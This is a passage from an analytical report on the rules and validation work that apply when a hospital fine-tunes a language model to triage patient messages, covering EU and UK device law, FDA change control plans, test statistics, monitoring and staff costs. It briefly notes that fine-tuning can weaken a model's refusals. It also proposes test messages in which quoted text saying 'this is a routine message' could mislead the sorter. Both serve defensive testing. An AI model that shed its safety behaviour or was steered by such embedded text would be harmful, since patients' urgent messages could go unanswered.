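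In practice, no hospital that fine-tunes a model for its own use will become the provider of a general-purpose model. This is sensible, since a copyright policy wouldn't make the sorter any safer. But the threshold measures computing rather than changes in behaviour, and an adapter trained with far less computing can still greatly weaken a model's refusals, as Guo and colleagues found with Llama.

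### Is an in-house device high-risk?

The Act's strictest requirements for providers apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. These requirements include rules on training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. A medical device can become high-risk in two ways.

The first is under Article 6(1), which makes a device high-risk if AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and if the device rules require an outside body to assess it. In its FAQ on the Act, MDCG (2025) concludes that an in-house device isn't high-risk under this article, because Article 5(5) removes the outside assessment. A company that sold the same sorter would probably need a notified body, which would make its version high-risk. MDCG recognises that in-house AI has risks of its own and promises further guidance.

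MDCG's conclusion is the better reading, although the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) could support an argument against it. Under the draft, a manufacturer can't avoid high-risk status by choosing a procedure without an outside assessor when the law offers a choice. But a hospital that relies on Article 5(5) isn't making that choice, because the article exempts it from all the procedures. However, the draft doesn't mention in-house devices.

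The second way is through Annex III, a list of high-risk uses that includes emergency patient triage. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives the example of a system that decides the order in which an emergency department sees patients. One paragraph applies Annex III to triage systems whenever Article 6(1) doesn't apply, which would cover an in-house device. A later paragraph mentions only triage systems that aren't medical devices. A hospital that built its own triage system for an emergency department would be unwise to rely on the later paragraph to avoid Annex III.

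The message sorter is harder to classify. The Commission excludes appointment scheduling because it is unrelated to life-threatening emergencies, but includes a chatbot that assesses the urgency of messages to an emergency mental health service. The sorter isn't used by an emergency service, but its purpose is to find emergencies among the messages in an inbox. The Act also exempts some tools that only prepare information for a person, but the Commission's example of an exempt triage tool only displays facts and doesn't rank patients.

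If the sorter counted as high-risk under Annex III, the hospital would have to meet the full requirements, but it would assess its own compliance. MDCG explains that the Act uses internal control for this part of the list, without a notified body. High-risk status would therefore mean more paperwork and potentially large fines, but still no independent test of whether the model finds urgent messages.

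### Where EU law stands in December 2026

The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements, which were due to start in August 2026, through a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament approved the package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It was in force by late July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The requirements will now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

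A system already in use before the rules start to apply to it is mostly exempt until someone significantly changes its design, though systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. This gives a hospital a reason to launch early, but retraining an adapter could end the exemption if it counts as a significant change.

The Omnibus also lets the Commission switch off AI Act requirements that duplicate device law. A December 2025 proposal to revise both device regulations would go further. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the proposal would make device law the main rulebook for medical AI, and that the AI requirements would probably move into rules under the MDR. In-house devices are exempt from most of the MDR, so these new rules would affect hospitals only if lawmakers also added them to the conditions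 for the exemption or to the basic safety requirements.

The proposal would also relax the ban on transfers, allowing a transfer when patient safety or public health justifies it. That could let a hospital give its adapter to a neighbouring hospital. Until the EU adopts the proposal, the existing conditions still apply.

### Britain

Great Britain left the EU before the MDR took effect, and its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 still follow older EU directives. They apply mainly to devices placed on the market. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) doesn't count a device as on the market if a hospital makes it and uses it only on its own patients, within one legal entity. The hospital doesn't need to publish a declaration or show that no commercial product would meet the need. Northern Ireland still follows the EU's device regulations, so hospitals there must meet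 Article 5(5).

Britain limits sharing in much the same way as the EU. Each National Health Service (NHS) trust in England, which runs one or more hospitals, is a separate legal entity, so a trust that gave its adapter to another trust could lose the exemption.

English hospitals must follow NHS standards for the clinical safety of health software. DCB0129 applies to whoever makes the software and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it, so a trust that builds its own sorter must follow both. A clinician with suitable training must oversee a list of possible hazards, such as a missed heart attack, and a written argument that the trust has reduced each risk enough. These standards suit the sorter better than a general quality system does, but the trust approves its own argument.

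In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission to advise it on regulating AI in healthcare, with recommendations due in 2026. The commission asked for evidence between December 2025 and February 2026, and one of its main questions was how to divide responsibility between the companies that make AI, the organisations that use it and individual clinicians. A hospital that fine-tunes its own model is both a maker and a user. The commission can only advise, so the exemption remains until the government changes the regulations.

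### Lessons for the United States, and evidence on compliance

American lawyers mostly argue about whether a hospital's own model is a device. Article 5(5) shows that a legislature can treat a hospital as a manufacturer and still give it lighter duties than a company. Congress could do the same for software without deciding whether a laboratory test is a product or a service.

The public declaration would be the easiest condition for the United States to copy. No one has a list of American hospitals' own models, just as FDA had no list of laboratory tests when the biotin problem was discovered. But the European version is weak because each hospital can publish its declaration on its own website and leave out how well the device performs. A shared register with test results would be more useful, and H.R. 8890 proposes something similar for laboratory tests.

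The requirement to show that no product on the market would meet the hospital's need is less clearly worth copying. The FDA planned a similar condition for hospital laboratories in its 2024 rule. Such a requirement protects patients if commercial products have been better tested, but it could also force a hospital to replace a model it has tested on its own patients with one it hasn't.

There is little evidence on how well European hospitals comply with Article 5(5), which has applied to their software for more than five years. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites an EU-commissioned study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the AI Act, but that figure measures confidence about future duties rather than current compliance. Compliance is also hard to measure, because a count of the declarations hospitals have published would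 miss any hospital that built a model and never declared it.

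## What would a hospital have to test, and when would it have to test again?

Before nurses rely on the message sorter, the 200-bed hospital would have to show that the sorter finds urgent messages from the hospital's own patients. Ideally, the test would use a few hundred urgent messages that the engineer hasn't used for training. The hospital would have to repeat part of this work whenever the model or its patient population changed. No American rule clearly requires this for hospital software, although CLIA requires something similar when a laboratory modifies a test.

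### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals can't rely on a developer's own results, as American hospitals found with a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells electronic record systems, offered the tool to its customers, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic reported that the tool ranked a patient with sepsis as higher risk than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test on their own hospital's patients, in which the figure was 63%. Guessing would give 50%. At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis and still raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

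The news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had revised the tool and now advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. Local training may well improve such a tool, but each hospital then runs a slightly different model, which only that hospital can test.

Some health systems already require local tests. At the University of Wisconsin's health system, a committee requires staff to test every predictive model on the system's own live data, whether a vendor or the university built it (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022, *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*). By 2022 the committee had overseen ten deployments and had kept one model out of use because it performed badly.

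### Writing down what the sorter is for

The hospital should start by stating the model's intended use, because a test result applies only to the use that was tested. The statement might specify that the model sorts English text messages from adult patients into "urgent" and "routine", that registered nurses act on the labels, and that they read every routine message by the end of the day. It also has to define "urgent", for example as needing a nurse's attention within an hour. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses four classes, from self-care to emergency referral. These would separate a patient who should call an ambulance from one who needs a call back today, but the hospital would need enough labelled examples of each class.

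The deadline for routine messages limits the harm done when the sorter misses an urgent one. Suppose 100 messages are waiting, 8 of them urgent, and the sorter flags 20, including 7 of the 8. If nurses read in order of arrival, an urgent message is on average about 50th in line. With the sorter, the seven it finds are on average about 10th, and the one it misses is about 60th. That patient waits only a little longer than before if the nurses clear the queue, but the same miss could be far more dangerous if they leave routine messages until the next day.

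### Test messages and reference labels

The engineer should set the test messages aside before training. They should come from later months than the training messages, because the hospital will use the model on future messages. They should also come from different patients, because one patient may write about the same problem many times.

The best recent template for such a test is *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 2,000 messages from patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio who were on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. They excluded purely administrative messages, such as those about billing. They used another 570 messages to train several tools and 710 more to set each tool's alert threshold, which they fixed before the main test. Because 41 of the 1,679 patients in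 the test set also had messages in the training set, they reported a separate analysis without those patients.

Keeping the 710 messages separate avoids the common mistake of using the same test to choose an adapter and to report how well it works. Suppose an engineer trains ten adapters, each of which would find 90% of urgent messages in the long run. On a test with 100 urgent messages, each score would vary by about 3 percentage points by chance, and the best of ten independent scores would average nearly 95%. Reporting that score would overstate how well the chosen adapter works. The effect is smaller when all ten adapters are tested on the same messages, but it doesn't disappear.

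The hospital also needs reliable labels for the test. If it used the nurses' past labels, it would miss any mistakes that the model had copied from them, so clinicians should label the messages again without seeing the model's answers. In Basu and colleagues' study, three physicians independently judged whether each message described a hazard. The majority judgment became the label, and a senior physician settled any remaining disagreements.

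The clinicians' agreement limits what the test can show. Simple percentages make it look better than it is, because most messages are routine and two people who hardly think about them will still usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two nurses each mark 80 of 1,000 messages as urgent and agree on 95% of the labels. Chance alone would give 0.92² + 0.08² = 85.3% agreement, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.853) / 0.147 = 0.66. The nurses disagree on 50 messages, so of the 105 that at least one of them marked as urgent, both marked only 55. The three physicians scored 0.82 on a version of kappa for more than two people, which is high for this kind of judgement. If the hospital's clinicians score much lower, they should improve the definition of "urgent" before anyone tests a model against it.

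### Why overall accuracy misleads

Most messages aren't urgent, so a sorter can be right most of the time and still miss nearly every emergency. The table gives results for five of the tools that Basu and colleagues tested. Two learned from the network's own messages: XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and logistic regression, which weighs the words in each message. The other three are general language models that the researchers instructed to put safety first and escalate when in doubt.

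| Tool | Hazards found (of 165) | Messages flagged (of 2,000) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained locally | 160 | 1,825 | 16.5% |
| XGBoost, trained locally | 70 | 577 | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 53 | 305 | 81.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 49 | 286 | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 3 | 13 | 91.4% |

The most accurate tool missed 162 of 165 hazards, and a program that always answered "routine" would have been slightly more accurate. Logistic regression found almost every hazard, but only by flagging 91% of all messages as urgent. Flagging 91% at random would have found about 150 hazards. The logistic regression tool could be adjusted to flag fewer messages, but at a setting that found 85.5% of hazards, it still flagged 73% of messages, which would barely help nurses decide which to read first.

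A hospital therefore has to report at least the share of urgent messages that the sorter misses and the share of all messages that it flags. It should choose a limit for each beforehand, such as missing under 5% and flagging under 25%. None of the tools or combinations in the study came close to meeting both limits.

These results are a strong reason not to assume that a capable model can sort messages, but they don't show that a fine-tuned open-weight model would do as badly, since the study didn't include one. The local tools also learned from only 570 messages, while the 200-bed hospital has a few thousand, and newer general models have come out since. With an open-weight model, the hospital can read the probability that the model gives to the word "urgent" and choose how high it must be to flag a message. The three general models in the study returned only a yes or no, so the researchers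 couldn't adjust them this way.

### How many urgent messages does the test need?

Suppose a sorter finds every urgent message in the test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, and statistics can set a limit on how high. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses among n urgent messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

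Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

A sorter that found all 165 hazards in Basu and colleagues' test could therefore still miss about 1.8% of hazards in the long run. To show a miss rate under 1%, it would have to find 300 hazards without missing one. Only 8.25% of the messages in that study described a hazard, so a hospital with a similar mix would have to label about 3,600 messages to find 300 that did.

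A real sorter will probably miss some urgent messages, which raises the number needed. The table gives approximate figures, using the same 8.25% share of urgent messages.

| Misses in the test | Urgent messages needed to show under 5% | Total to label | Urgent messages needed to show under 1% | Total to label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 730 | 300 | 3,600 |
| 1 | 95 | 1,150 | 475 | 5,750 |
| 3 | 155 | 1,900 | 775 | 9,400 |
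| 5 | 210 | 2,550 | 1,050 | 12,700 |

A 5% limit is realistic for a 200-bed hospital, but 1% probably isn't. Whether 5% is safe enough depends on how soon nurses read the routine messages.

The calculation is valid only if the test messages resemble the ones the model will receive. Basu and colleagues also tried 41 physician-written scenarios, 27 of which described hazards. When Claude Opus 4.7 could look up similar labelled messages, it found all 27, and the formula suggests a miss rate of at most about 11%. But with the same help, it missed 129 of the 165 hazards in the real messages, or 78%. The formula accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. It can't correct for physicians writing more clearly than patients do, or for patients describing emergencies in ways that textbooks don't.

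### Patient groups and repeatability

An average over all patients can hide a group for whom the sorter works badly. Hispanic patients made up 3.7% of those in the Medicaid study, so about six of its 165 hazards would be theirs if hazards were equally common in every group. A sorter that found all six could still miss up to 39% of that group's urgent messages. (The 3/n rule would give 50%, because it is inaccurate for very small numbers.) Basu and colleagues attached a warning to results for any group with fewer than 30 hazards.

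A small hospital can collect additional urgent messages from its smaller patient groups, going back several years if necessary. It can also check whether changing only the stated age or sex in a message changes the model's label. This check needs no new urgent messages, but it doesn't show whether the model correctly labels chest pain as described by older patients or patients writing in a second language.

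Repeatability is easier to check. The engineer sends the same 500 messages through the sorter five times and counts the labels that change. If the software always picks the most probable word, few labels should change, but processing messages in different batches can cause tiny numerical differences that change a label when two options are almost equally probable. A nurse who sees a message move from routine to urgent after a restart would have good reason to distrust the sorter.

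### Safety tests and rare failures

The engineer should run each safety test on the base model and then on the fine-tuned one, with the same prompts, settings and scoring. Otherwise the hospital can't tell whether fine-tuning caused a failure. Because safety scores vary between runs, the engineer should also repeat each test several times.

Many of these tests use another language model to judge the answers. That judge can make mistakes, and updating it can change the scores even when the hospital's model hasn't changed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA's guidance on updates to AI devices sets no validation thresholds for such judges. The hospital should therefore use the same version of the judge throughout and have a clinician check a sample of its decisions.

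Some dangerous failures are too rare for ordinary tests to find. Suppose a model that drafts discharge summaries puts another patient's details into 1 summary in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 summaries has a 90% chance of including no such error. By the 3/n rule, the hospital would need 30,000 summaries without this error to show that the rate was under 1 in 10,000.

A hospital can instead test situations where it expects the failure. For example, a patient with chest pain might reply to an automatic reminder, leaving the words "this is a routine message" in the quoted text. The engineer could write 300 emergencies with quoted text like this. If the sorter labels all 300 as urgent, its miss rate on such messages is probably under 1%. If 1 in 1,000 real messages is an emergency of this kind, the sorter would probably miss fewer than 1 message in 100,000 for this reason.

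Testing deliberately chosen cases takes far less work than a huge random test, but it covers only the failures that someone thought of, and the hospital has to estimate how often each situation occurs. It also doesn't measure everyday performance. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes a robot that sorted blood tubes with 99.98% accuracy in a trial with planted errors, and warns against expecting the same figure in routine work. The hospital needs a random sample to estimate how often the sorter fails and a chosen one to look for its worst failures.

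### A silent trial, then monitoring

In a silent trial, the sorter labels messages as they arrive, but nurses don't see the labels and keep reading in order of arrival. This can reveal problems that a test on old messages can't, such as a portal that cuts off long messages or a server that takes ten minutes to respond on Monday mornings. If the hospital receives 200 messages a day and 8.25% are urgent, it will collect 300 urgent ones in about 18 days. It can also record how long urgent patients wait under the existing system, to check later whether the sorter helped.

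After launch, the hospital has to watch for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* describes AI models as evolving when exposed to new data, but the message sorter's parameters stay fixed until the engineer retrains it. Its accuracy can still fall if the messages change, for example because a new clinic opens, a flu season starts, or patients begin writing with a chatbot's help.

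The simplest signal is the share of messages that the sorter flags. If it normally flags 40 of 200 messages a day, chance alone will rarely take the count below 23 or above 57. Someone should investigate a day outside that range, but it doesn't prove that the model is wrong. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad make the same point about laboratories that use patients' results to monitor their equipment. The season, the patients' ages or a change in referrals can shift those results even when the test is working properly.

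Measuring misses directly is better. Nurses eventually read the routine messages, so the hospital can give them a button to report one that should have been urgent. With 330 urgent messages a month and a 5% miss rate, they should find about 16 misses, give or take 4. If the miss rate rose to 10%, they would find about 33, a difference that would be noticeable within a month.

However, nurses who see the label "routine" may read less carefully and press the button too rarely, so somebody also has to check messages without seeing the labels. Clinicians will find more misses among messages that scored just below the cutoff for "urgent", and among routine messages from patients who arrived in the emergency department within two days, than in a random sample. At a 5% miss rate, only about 1 in 200 messages marked routine is really urgent, so a random monthly check of 100 would find about one every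 two months.

The hospital should decide in advance what would make it switch the sorter off. Switching it off is safe because the nurses can go back to reading in order of arrival. The hospital should also record which version of the adapter produced each label. PYMNTS's *Healthcare AI Rules Shift Risk From Regulators to Hospitals* points out that after a mistake it can be hard to work out which version of an algorithm was running.

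Monitoring can also show that a model has stopped being useful. The Wisconsin system used a model to predict busy days in an emergency department so managers could call in an extra doctor. The model worked, but average demand rose so much that the hospital increased its daily staffing, and the committee retired the model.

### Four changes that call for new tests

Retraining the adapter every quarter on recent messages can teach the sorter about a new clinic or a new drug. It also produces a different adapter, whose behaviour can vary even if the data is the same. If the engineer uses only the past three months of messages, the training data for an adapter made in winter will include few cases of heatstroke. The nurses' recent labels may also reflect the sorter's suggestions, so retraining on them can reinforce its mistakes.

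The engineer should run the old and new adapters on the same test messages, including some from the latest quarter and a permanent set of rare emergencies. Suppose that, out of 300 urgent messages, the new adapter misses 8 that the old one found and finds 5 that the old one missed. Its miss rate is then 3/300, or 1 percentage point, higher. The standard error of that difference depends only on the 13 messages where the adapters disagree, and is about √13/300, or 1.2 points. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 1 + 1.645 × 1.2, so the new adapter is probably no more than 3 points worse. The hospital should compare this bound with a limit it set before the test. The engineer should also repeat the safety tests and the checks on patient groups, but a few days of silent running would be enough because the surrounding software hasn't changed.

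An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Software can round each parameter to one of 16 levels, which takes only half a byte. The compressed copy is about 4 gigabytes and can run on cheaper hardware. Nearly every parameter in it differs slightly from the original, though people often treat the two as the same model.

Rounding can also damage the fine-tuning if the engineer merges the adapter into the model before compressing it. Suppose the levels are 0.01 apart, and the adapter has raised one parameter from 0.032 to 0.033. Both values round to 0.03, so the change disappears. Another parameter, raised from 0.0345 to 0.0355, goes from 0.03 to 0.04 after rounding, which is ten times the intended change. A separate adapter stays intact, but it then adjusts a base model that differs from the one it was trained with.

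The hospital doesn't need new labels for this test. The engineer can run the existing test messages through both copies and check every label that changed, paying most attention to urgent messages that only the full copy labelled urgent. Compression can also shift the model's probabilities, so the engineer may have to reset the probability threshold for "urgent". The hospital also needs to repeat the safety tests because the rounding affects all the model's behaviour, including behaviour unrelated to sorting.

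If the hospital switches to a new base model, it has to train a new adapter, because an adapter fits only one base model. The new base model may lose more or less of its safety behaviour during fine-tuning than the old one did. Much of the model's skill may also come from the fine-tuning. The two fine-tuned models in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* scored 15 and 16 points higher at sorting an inbox than untuned models of the same size.

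Even without fine-tuning, switching models can greatly change the results. *Enhancing large language model clinical support information* reports that average scores on one clinical writing task ranged from 78.0 to 96.0 depending on which model did the writing. The smaller GPT-5 mini scored higher than the older GPT-4o, so a switch can improve results, but the hospital has to test to find out. After a switch, the hospital should repeat the whole plan, including the silent trial. It can reuse the labelled messages as long as the engineer hasn't used them to choose or train the new model.

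The sorter would need another test if the hospital began using it for a new group of patients. Suppose the hospital takes over a children's clinic. Parents now write the messages, describe symptoms they can't feel themselves, and worry about different emergencies, so the original test provides almost no evidence about how well the sorter handles their messages. The engineer may see no reason to retest it because its parameters haven't changed.

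The hospital needs to test the model on at least 60 urgent messages from the new group, with no misses, to show a miss rate under 5%. If the clinic sends 10 messages a day and the usual 8.25% are urgent, collecting them will take about 73 days. Until then, nurses should read the clinic's messages in order of arrival. The hospital also needs to repeat the tests that check whether a patient's age or background changes the label. It doesn't need to repeat the other safety tests unless it retrains the adapter.

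### FDA's change control plans

Manufacturers of AI devices face the same problem, because a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to FDA. Congress has let the agency approve some changes in advance, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how. According to Knobbe Martens, a law firm, FDA issued guidance under the same title on 18 August 2025.

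A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each change, how often the manufacturer expects to make it, and whether people or software will install it. The modification protocol describes the data, the retraining, the tests and the results that count as a pass. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests address those risks. FDA reviews the plan as part of its review of the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes without asking FDA again, as long as it follows the plan.

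FDA recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, typically changes such as retraining on new data of the same kind. A plan can also cover changes for a particular group of patients within the population for which FDA authorised the device, once the manufacturer has enough data on them. It can't change the intended use, and FDA thinks most changes to the patients or conditions the device is stated to be for would be hard to judge in advance. Under this approach, a plan for a tool that sorts adult patients' messages would not cover its use in the children's clinic.

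The guidance also allows local adaptations, in which copies of a device change differently at different sites. A company could therefore ask FDA to authorise a message sorter together with a procedure for fine-tuning it at each hospital. The plan would have to explain which local conditions justify a change and how the company would test each copy. This might suit a small hospital better than building its own model, because the company would remain responsible for the result.

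If a manufacturer breaks its authorised plan, for example by installing an update that failed the plan's pass mark, FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to ship across state lines. The agency can seize such devices or ask a court to stop their sale.

An update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, is an example of a plan in use. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the developers had to show that the new version met the original's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity and did no worse than the original in each subgroup. They used a locked test set with no patients from the training data.

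Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found authorised plans for only 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for (the three parts and a way of notifying users).

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure: 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a plan. The two counts are hard to reconcile, because 28 plans in 2024 would leave only 15 for 2023 and 2025 together. A lawyer interviewed by PYMNTS put the rise at roughly 2% to 10% in a year, without giving a source. By any of these figures, most manufacturers still don't use a plan. Dabek and colleagues conclude that unidentified barriers remain.

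### A plan for the message sorter

FDA authorises a plan only together with a device, so a hospital that hasn't applied for clearance can't get one approved. It can still use the format. For quarterly retraining, the plan might look like this:

| Part | What the hospital might write |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the adapter every quarter on the past year's messages, with labels that clinicians have checked. Keep the same base model, training settings, labels and adult patients. |
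| Modification protocol | Compare the old and new adapters on at least 300 urgent messages from patients outside the training data. Install the new one only if it is less than 5 points worse at the 95% upper bound, misses under 5% overall, flags under 25% of messages and passes the safety tests. Keep the old adapter ready to restore. |
| Impact assessment | Retraining should help with new clinics and new wording. It could also copy nurses' mistakes, lose rare emergencies or weaken safety behaviour. Blind labels, the permanent set of emergencies and the repeated safety tests address these risks in turn. |

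The limit on overall misses prevents a slow decline. If the hospital compared each adapter only with the previous one, four updates in a year could each be 3 points worse and still pass, for a total decline of 12 points.

A compressed copy could have its own entry in the plan, with a limit on how many urgent labels may change. A new base model shouldn't have one, because nobody can say in advance which tests a future model will need. The hospital should also date the plan before the first retraining and have someone other than the engineer sign it, because an engineer who has spent a week on a new adapter will be tempted to accept a slightly worse result.

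## Can small institutions carry the validation burden?

A 200-bed hospital could probably spare the staff time to test its message sorter properly, roughly 320 hours before launch and 370 hours a year afterwards. A much smaller hospital probably couldn't do this alone, because it would need just as many test messages.

### What hospitals test now

The best evidence comes from the American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey. In *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers of 2,425 hospitals. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 65% of these hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had checked the models for accuracy and 44% had checked them for bias.

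The 2024 figures in the table come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). The first column covers 2,080 hospitals, and the others cover the roughly 1,600 that used predictive models. "Tests" means the hospital had evaluated all or most of its models on local data.

| Hospitals in 2024 | Use predictive AI | Users that built some of their own | Users that test accuracy | Users that test for bias |
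|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 50% | 71% | 57% |
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 46% | 65% | 52% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 80% | 53% | 75% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 53% | 74% | 61% |
| Rural | 56% | 43% | 60% | 50% |
| Urban | 81% | 53% | 75% | 61% |
| Independent | 37% | 23% | 41% | 31% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 55% | 76% | 62% |

Belonging to a system makes a much bigger difference than size to whether a hospital tests its models for accuracy. Small hospitals test accuracy almost as often as large ones, but independent hospitals test it little more than half as often as hospitals in systems. A system can employ one team to build and test models for all its hospitals, which probably also explains why so many small hospitals report "self-developed" models. These are simple comparisons, so some of the gap may come from differences in money or record software. Still, the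 200-bed hospital's chances of testing its sorter well seem to depend heavily on whether it belongs to a system.

Hospitals that build their own models test more often than those that only buy them. Nong and colleagues think this is because building and testing take similar skills, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Among independent hospitals, 37% use predictive AI and 23% of those build some of it, which is about 9% of all independent hospitals. So a poorly tested model in an independent hospital is currently more likely to have been bought than built there.

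*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) draws on answers from 2,203 hospitals in 2025. By then 69% used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI, and 29% of the generative AI users said they had developed some of it themselves. The researchers think "self-developed" mostly means adjusting a commercial model, for example by writing prompts. None of these figures is specifically about fine-tuned language models, and nobody knows how many American hospitals have changed a language model's parameters.

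Many hospitals adopted generative AI before they had a routine for testing simpler models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) uses a 2024 survey to examine whether hospitals checked their predictive models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch. Of 1,752 hospitals that used predictive models, 47% did all three for most of their models, and 33% did none of the three for most of their models. In the second group, 28% already had generative AI in their record systems.

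The survey also can't show how good the tests were. A hospital that ran 50 old cases through a model could give the same answer as one that ran a silent trial. Healthcare Innovation's *Experts* (2025) quotes Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, as saying he didn't believe any American health system could validate an algorithm in clinical use. That was one official's opinion, but it could be true even though most hospitals say they test.

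### Why monitoring goes undone

*Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) is based on interviews with 21 people about what happens to models after launch. Ten were clinical informaticists, who manage the use of data and software in patient care. The others were computer scientists, clinicians, and specialists in law and ethics.

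Nearly all the interviewees knew that models get worse as patients and practices change, but none described a well-resourced system for catching it. A chief medical informatics officer at a major academic centre said that about five years earlier the centre had monitored nothing, and that it started with yearly checks of its models. Another interviewee recalled a laboratory computer system that produced wrong results for six months. Staff found out only because a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

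The interviewees tended to think monitoring was somebody else's job. A machine-learning researcher doubted that researchers should check how a model performs in use. Others said IT departments were too busy maintaining old software, and that doctors had neither the time nor the training to spot a failing model. One informaticist described training junior engineers who then left for better-paid jobs, taking their knowledge of the models with them.

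Owens and colleagues also argue that hospitals benefit from not looking for problems, since they may escape liability for harm they never knew about. The interviews support this less well, because a lack of time and money could also explain why staff who knew about the risk did little. The interviewees were all involved in academic research, so the study provides little direct evidence about small hospitals. But if large centres with their own data scientists struggle to monitor models, a hospital with one engineer is unlikely to find it easier.

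The national survey points to the same problem. In 2024, 15% of hospitals using predictive AI didn't know whether anyone had tested its accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had tested it for bias, even though the survey was meant for the person at each hospital who knew most about its IT. Chang and colleagues also found that 74% of the hospitals held more than one person or group accountable for evaluation. They compare this to banks, which use several layers of checks. Shared accountability can work that way, but it can also let each group assume that another has done the evaluation.

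One interviewee suggested copying CLIA, under which every laboratory has a named director. The 200-bed hospital could do this at almost no cost by naming one clinician who must sign the test results and can switch the sorter off.

### Staff hours for the message sorter

The estimate below covers the tests described in the previous section. It uses the same 200 messages a day and a test set of about 3,600 messages, 300 of them urgent. The hours for each task are assumed, not measured.

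| Task | Assumptions | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on what "urgent" means | 3 clinicians, 4 hours each | 12 |
| Label the test messages | 3,600 messages, 2 nurses, 1 minute each | 120 |
| Settle disagreements | 1 physician, 180 messages, 2 minutes each | 6 |
| Prepare data, test accuracy and patient groups | 1 engineer, 2 weeks | 80 |
| Run safety tests and write difficult cases | 1 engineer, 1 week | 40 |
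| Run a silent trial for 18 days | 26 hours to set up, half an hour a day for the engineer, 5 seconds a message for nurses | 40 |
| Review the results and set limits | 4 people, 5 hours each | 20 |
| **Total before launch** | | **318** |
| Check the sorter's output weekly | 1 engineer, 1 hour a week | 52 |
| Recheck "routine" messages without seeing the labels | 1 nurse, 200 messages a month, 1 minute each | 40 |
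| Review results monthly | 3 people, 1 hour each | 36 |
| Retrain and retest every quarter | 1,000 new training labels from 1 nurse, 600 new test labels from each of 2 nurses, 3 days for the engineer | 243 |
| **Total each year after launch** | | **371** |

The work before launch would take one person about eight weeks full-time, and the yearly work would be about 18% of a full-time job. This estimate leaves out building the sorter, buying hardware and getting legal advice.

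*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* gives a rate of $52.71 an hour for a mix of clinic staff, including benefits, at 2022 wages. At that rate, the hospital would spend about $16,800 on testing before launch and $19,600 a year afterwards. Physicians and engineers cost more, so $100 an hour may be closer, which would raise the totals to about $32,000 and $37,000. The Brussels team put the equipment for a small model at under $50,000, so within two years a hospital could easily spend more on testing the sorter than on the equipment to run it.

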